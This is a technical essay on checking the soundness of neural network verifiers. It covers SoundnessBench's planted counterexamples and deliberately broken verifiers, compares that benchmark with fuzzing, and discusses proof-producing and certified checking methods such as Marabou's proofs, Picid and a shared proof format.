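Zhou and colleagues present these results as evidence that the benchmark works, since it exposes both bugs once they are large enough. But the bugs have to be very large. With 25 inputs and α = 0.25, the shrunken box contains 0.75²⁵ of the original volume, or less than 0.1%. A verifier could ignore the rest of the region and still pass on all four networks. A verifier that throws away a third of its subproblems could probably pass on all four too.

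### Why the bugs have to be so large

Zhou and colleagues don't explain the thresholds, but judging from the numbers, the faulty tools seem to lose the counterexample early and then run out of time.

Every coordinate of a planted point is at least 0.98ε from the original example, so shrinking the box by any α above 0.02 excludes the point. An α of 0.002 is usually enough, because only one coordinate has to fall outside the box. Yet no tool gave a false answer when α was below 0.26, because the tool still has to prove the property for the smaller box within 100 seconds. When α is small, the box reaches almost to the planted point, where the margin drops towards zero, so the tool needs very tight bounds. A larger α keeps the box further from that point and narrows every range, until the tool can finish the proof in time.

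Dropping subproblems works in a similar way. The part that contains the planted point survives n splits with probability (1 − β)ⁿ. At β = 0.1 this is only about 4% after 30 splits, so even a small β soon loses the counterexample. But the tool reports "verified" only when its pool is empty. If it splits every part in two and the bounds settle none of them, each round multiplies the size of the pool by

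2(1 − β)

At β = 0.1 the factor is 1.8, and 20 rounds turn one subproblem into more than 100,000. At β = 0.5 the factor is 1, and above that the pool tends to empty however poor the bounds are. The observed thresholds, from 0.38 to 0.46, are a little below 0.5, presumably because the bounds settle some parts. If they settle a share v of the remaining parts, the factor becomes 2(1 − β)(1 − v), so at β = 0.4 the pool shrinks once v exceeds one sixth.

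This would also explain why the first and last thresholds for β are never more than 0.04 apart, since a small change in β determines whether the pool grows or shrinks. For α the gap is as large as 0.34, perhaps because a single instance that becomes false only at a higher α is enough to raise the value at which all are false.

If this explanation is right, the test's sensitivity depends heavily on the verifier's speed. A bug hidden by a timeout may appear after an update that only makes the tool faster. Developers who test in private aren't bound by the competition's time limits, so they should allow much more than 100 seconds. They should also start with networks on which their tool can prove most of the regular instances. For α,β-CROWN with activation splitting, one of these is the 25-input network with two convolutions and ε = 0.2. A smaller artificial bug would probably show there, but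 Zhou and colleagues included neither that network nor activation splitting in this experiment.

But that network has only seven hidden counterexamples. A bug with a 35% chance of causing a false answer on each one, independently, would still have a 5% chance of causing none in all seven. Instances from the same network are probably not independent, which weakens the evidence further.

The thresholds are probably too pessimistic for errors other than bounds that are slightly too narrow. For example, the average-pooling bug in auto_LiRPA made it compute bounds for a different network, and the benchmark exposed the bug on two of the four pooling networks. A developer can find out which errors a test catches by repeating the experiment with more realistic bugs, such as a wrong sign in one bounding rule or a skipped alternative class.

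### Code that the benchmark never runs

A longer time limit does not help if the faulty code never runs. According to the description of α,β-CROWN in the report by Ladner and colleagues, auto_LiRPA supports recurrent networks, trigonometric functions and max pooling. SoundnessBench contains none of these. The competition's version of the benchmark has no pooling layers of any kind, so a tool with the average-pooling bug could have passed it.

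In the current instances, every input region is a box with the same radius in every coordinate, and every property concerns the predicted class. The VNN-LIB 2.0 format also allows linear conditions that tie several inputs together, and properties that involve more than one network or use the same network twice. Ladner and colleagues report that tools in the 2026 competition fell back on the old format when given a construct they did not recognize. The code for these features is new and so more likely to contain bugs, but these instances cannot test it.

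Some errors may also appear only on large networks. For example, a verifier that runs out of memory on a graphics processor might split its subproblems into smaller batches and then recombine the results. If it matched results to the wrong subproblems, tests on networks with at most 75 inputs might never expose the error.

### How far the comparison with fuzzing holds

Zhou and colleagues defend the small scale by comparing their method to fuzzing, which does work on verifiers for ordinary programs. In *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers*, Nauta, Gerhold and Huisman (2026) describe a prototype fuzzer that uncovered several issues in one of these, VerCors. They recommend fuzzing because such tools are often too large and complex to verify in full. The same is true of the leading neural network verifiers.

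Zhou and colleagues use the comparison to argue that test inputs don't have to be realistic, and it is fair on that point. Random data on a 5 × 5 grid exposed a real bug in a library that two leading tools share.

The comparison with fuzzing is misleading about quantity. A fuzzer relies on trying very many inputs quickly, while SoundnessBench has 26 fixed networks, each trained for 5,000 epochs against a strong attack. Many fuzzers also record which parts of the program each input has run and favour inputs that reach new parts, whereas Zhou and colleagues chose their nine designs by hand. The average-pooling bug depended on the relation between two settings, and the benchmark exposed it because one design happened to combine them in the right way. A fuzzer that varied these settings in tiny random networks and compared the bounds with sampled values would probably have found the bug within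 minutes.

A fuzzer has a different weakness, which is that it can trigger a failure without detecting it. A crash is obvious, but a false "verified" looks the same as a true one, and comparing bounds with samples exposes only some of the errors behind it. A planted counterexample shows immediately that the answer is wrong, which justifies the heavy compute needed for training. A developer could sensibly use both methods, with thousands of quickly generated random networks to test the bounding rules and a few dozen trained ones to test the final answer.

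### A proof that a small program can check

A user who depends on one particular "verified" answer learns little from the verifier's good record on other networks. The verifier can instead produce a proof of that answer, which a small independent program then checks. If a bug caused a wrong answer, the check should fail.

The toy network with two ReLUs is enough to show what such a proof looks like. It computes a = max(s, 0) and b = max(−s, 0), where s is the sum of the inputs and lies between −4 and 4, and its output is z = −a − b. To prove that z stays above −5, the verifier has to rule out any solution to these three conditions:

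2a − s ≤ 4

2b + s ≤ 4

−a − b ≤ −5

The first two are the straight-line upper bounds on the ReLUs, and the third states that z is −5 or lower. Multiply the third condition by 2 and add all three. On the left everything cancels, and the result is

0 ≤ 4 + 4 − 10 = −2

This is false, so no values of a, b and s satisfy all three conditions, and there is no counterexample. The multipliers 1, 1 and 2 are the certificate. Farkas' lemma guarantees that nonnegative multipliers like these exist for every system of linear inequalities without a solution.

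Checking the multipliers requires only multiplication and addition, although finding them requires a solver. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the checking time grows only in proportion to the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the numbers. According to *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025), a certificate for a system with d variables needs at most d + 1 inequalities. The example has three variables and uses three inequalities.

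The checker must also confirm that the conditions follow from the network. For example, the bug that makes every ReLU's upper limit too small by 1 leads to a false "verified" for z > −3.5. When s is positive, the faulty verifier would combine a ≤ 3 with a ≥ 3.5 and get 0 ≤ −0.5. The arithmetic is correct, but a ≤ 3 is not among the network's conditions. The checker would require a derivation of a ≤ 3, and it would reject the proof because the verifier can derive only a ≤ 4 from a = s and s ≤ 4.

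If the verifier had to split, the proof is a tree. Each split fixes one ReLU as active on one branch and inactive on the other, and each leaf has its own multipliers. The checker confirms that every split has both branches and repeats the arithmetic at each leaf. If the verifier had dropped a subproblem, the tree would be missing a leaf.

### Proofs from Marabou

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, were the first to build this into a neural network verifier, Marabou. Marabou tightens its bounds thousands of times in one run, and storing a proof of every step would take too much memory. Their version keeps two lists of multipliers per variable, one for the current lower bound and one for the current upper bound, and updates them whenever a bound changes. Each list shows how to derive its bound directly from the original conditions. Tightenings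 that depend on the shape of the ReLU need a separate entry naming one of a fixed set of rules.

They tested it on 113 "verified" answers about the aircraft collision networks. Writing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them took less time than the verification. Of more than 1.46 million leaves, 77 failed the check, which left 97 of the 113 answers with a complete proof. cvc5, a slower solver that uses exact arithmetic, then proved each of the 77 leaves in under 20 seconds, so the answers were right and only their proofs were faulty.

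The 5.7% probably understates the true overhead, because Isac and colleagues had to switch off several of Marabou's bound-tightening methods for which it could not yet write proofs. The proofs also began only after preprocessing, a first stage in which Marabou simplifies the problem, so an error in that stage could lead to a valid proof of the wrong statement.

The proofs can be extremely large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) shrinks them by working backwards from each leaf and deleting every intermediate result that the contradiction does not use. Its best method reduced proof size by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. No such method can make every proof short unless NP equals coNP, which is an open question in the theory of computation.

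A later tool from the same group combines Marabou with a logic solver and writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format with several checkers. *Picid* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) runs the tool on four sets of competition problems and checks the proofs with Carcara. The table shows the results on a single processor core, with times averaged over the problems that all the compared configurations solved.

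| Networks | Neurons | "Verified" answers | Seconds to verify | Seconds to check | Proofs valid | Proofs with gaps | Proofs invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 | 98 | 256 | 173 | 97 | 1 | 0 |
| Control (CERSYVE) | 64 to 198 | 9 | 90 | 80 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Language (SafeNLP) | 128 | 249 | 19 | 50 | 203 | 0 | 0 |
| Handwritten digits | 512 to 1,024 | 212 | 58 | 9 | 204 | 0 | 0 |

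Of the 514 proofs with a result, 510 (99.2%) were valid, slightly below the 99.9% given in the paper's text. Another 54 answers have no checked proof, either because Picid solved the problem in preprocessing, where it writes no proof, or because Carcara ran out of time or memory.

The failures are the best evidence that the method works. On one control problem, Picid returned "verified" although Marabou had found a counterexample. Picid leaves gaps in a proof wherever its own multipliers fail a quick test, and the gaps in this proof showed which parts of the search could contain the error. They would have warned a user even without Marabou's result.

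But Picid accepts only networks with ReLUs. Marabou's 29 false verifications on SoundnessBench were all on tanh and transformer networks, for which neither version can produce a proof.

### A common format for several verifiers

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer presented a common proof format in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* at NeurIPS 2025 and added it to α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou. Zhou and colleagues object that proof production is restricted to a specific verifier and so can't test most other tools. That was a fair description of the 2022 work, but it no longer holds in general.

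Their proofs contain much less detail. For each leaf of the search, the file lists only which ReLUs the verifier had fixed as active or inactive, with no multipliers, bounds or weights. The checker reads the network from its original file, adds the conditions for one leaf, and uses Gurobi to check whether the resulting constraints have a solution. If every leaf is infeasible and the leaves cover all cases, the checker certifies the answer. A verifier that splits on neurons already has this information, so its developers have little to add to produce these proofs.

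The tests in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* used 400 true properties of 16 networks with up to 3,920 neurons. Within 1,000 seconds per problem, NeuralSAT and the new checker together completed 363, while Marabou and its own checker completed 70. Much of this difference comes from the verifiers' speed. Duong and colleagues also compared the checkers alone on 54 problems that Marabou had verified. The slowest check took 785 seconds with Marabou's checker and 38 seconds with the new one. Depending on the verifier and its settings, the new checker certified between 93.7% and 99.4% of the proofs it received. It handles fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs, but not residual networks, in which some connections skip layers.

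Because the proofs are short, the checker has more work to do. Many ReLUs in a leaf can still be either active or inactive (a median of 545 for NeuralSAT's proofs and 179 for α,β-CROWN's), so checking a leaf is itself a smaller verification problem. The result depends on Gurobi, which is a concern because Marabou's false answers in 2023 came from a step that used Gurobi. The paper suggests using several solvers to guard against this.

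### What the user still has to trust

With a checker, we have to trust a smaller program than the verifier. The one from Duong and colleagues has about 800 lines of code, compared with some 20,000 for α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT. They tested its core with CrossHair, which explores the possible paths through a program up to a limited depth. Carcara uses exact arithmetic, but nobody has proved it correct. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) went furthest. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, they rebuilt Marabou's checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, so that they could prove the checker itself correct. The rebuilt checker lacks some basic optimisations that verifiers use, which limits it to small networks.

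Every checker also has to read the network file and the property correctly. If a checker converted the network with the same faulty code as the verifier, it would certify a proof about the wrong network. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, so they don't account for rounding in the deployed program.

Proving the verifier's bounding rules in advance would remove the need to prove each bound separately. ProveSound, the system in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, can prove a rule for all networks at once, but only up to a chosen number of neurons in the previous layer.

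### Using tests and proofs together

A developer can run SoundnessBench overnight and has to repeat it only when the tool changes, so it adds no time to users' own runs. Proofs add time to every answer, and on the language networks, checking Picid's proofs took more than twice as long as finding them. Having to use a slower verifier or a simpler network may be a bigger drawback, since none of these proof systems covers the transformers, tanh and sigmoid networks in SoundnessBench. A planted counterexample works with any tool and on any network that the tester can train.

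For a ReLU network of moderate size in a safety-critical system, a checked proof is clearly stronger evidence than tests, because it covers the specific answer the user relies on and remains valid even if the verifier has bugs elsewhere. For other networks, tests are often the only evidence available. Developers need both, because a rejected proof may only mean that the certificate is faulty, as with the 77 leaves from Marabou, while a false answer on a planted counterexample is definitely a verifier error.

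Hidden counterexamples can also test the proof checkers. If an instance has a counterexample, every proof of "verified" must contain an error. Either no leaf of the proof tree contains the planted point, or the point satisfies all the true conditions of a leaf that the proof claims is infeasible. A checker that accepts such a proof has a bug. Sound verifiers don't produce false proofs, so the test can use proofs from the artificially broken ones. Dropping subproblems should produce trees with missing leaves, and shrinking bounds should produce leaves that still have solutions. Nobody seems to have published such a test, although the modified verifiers and planted points already exist.
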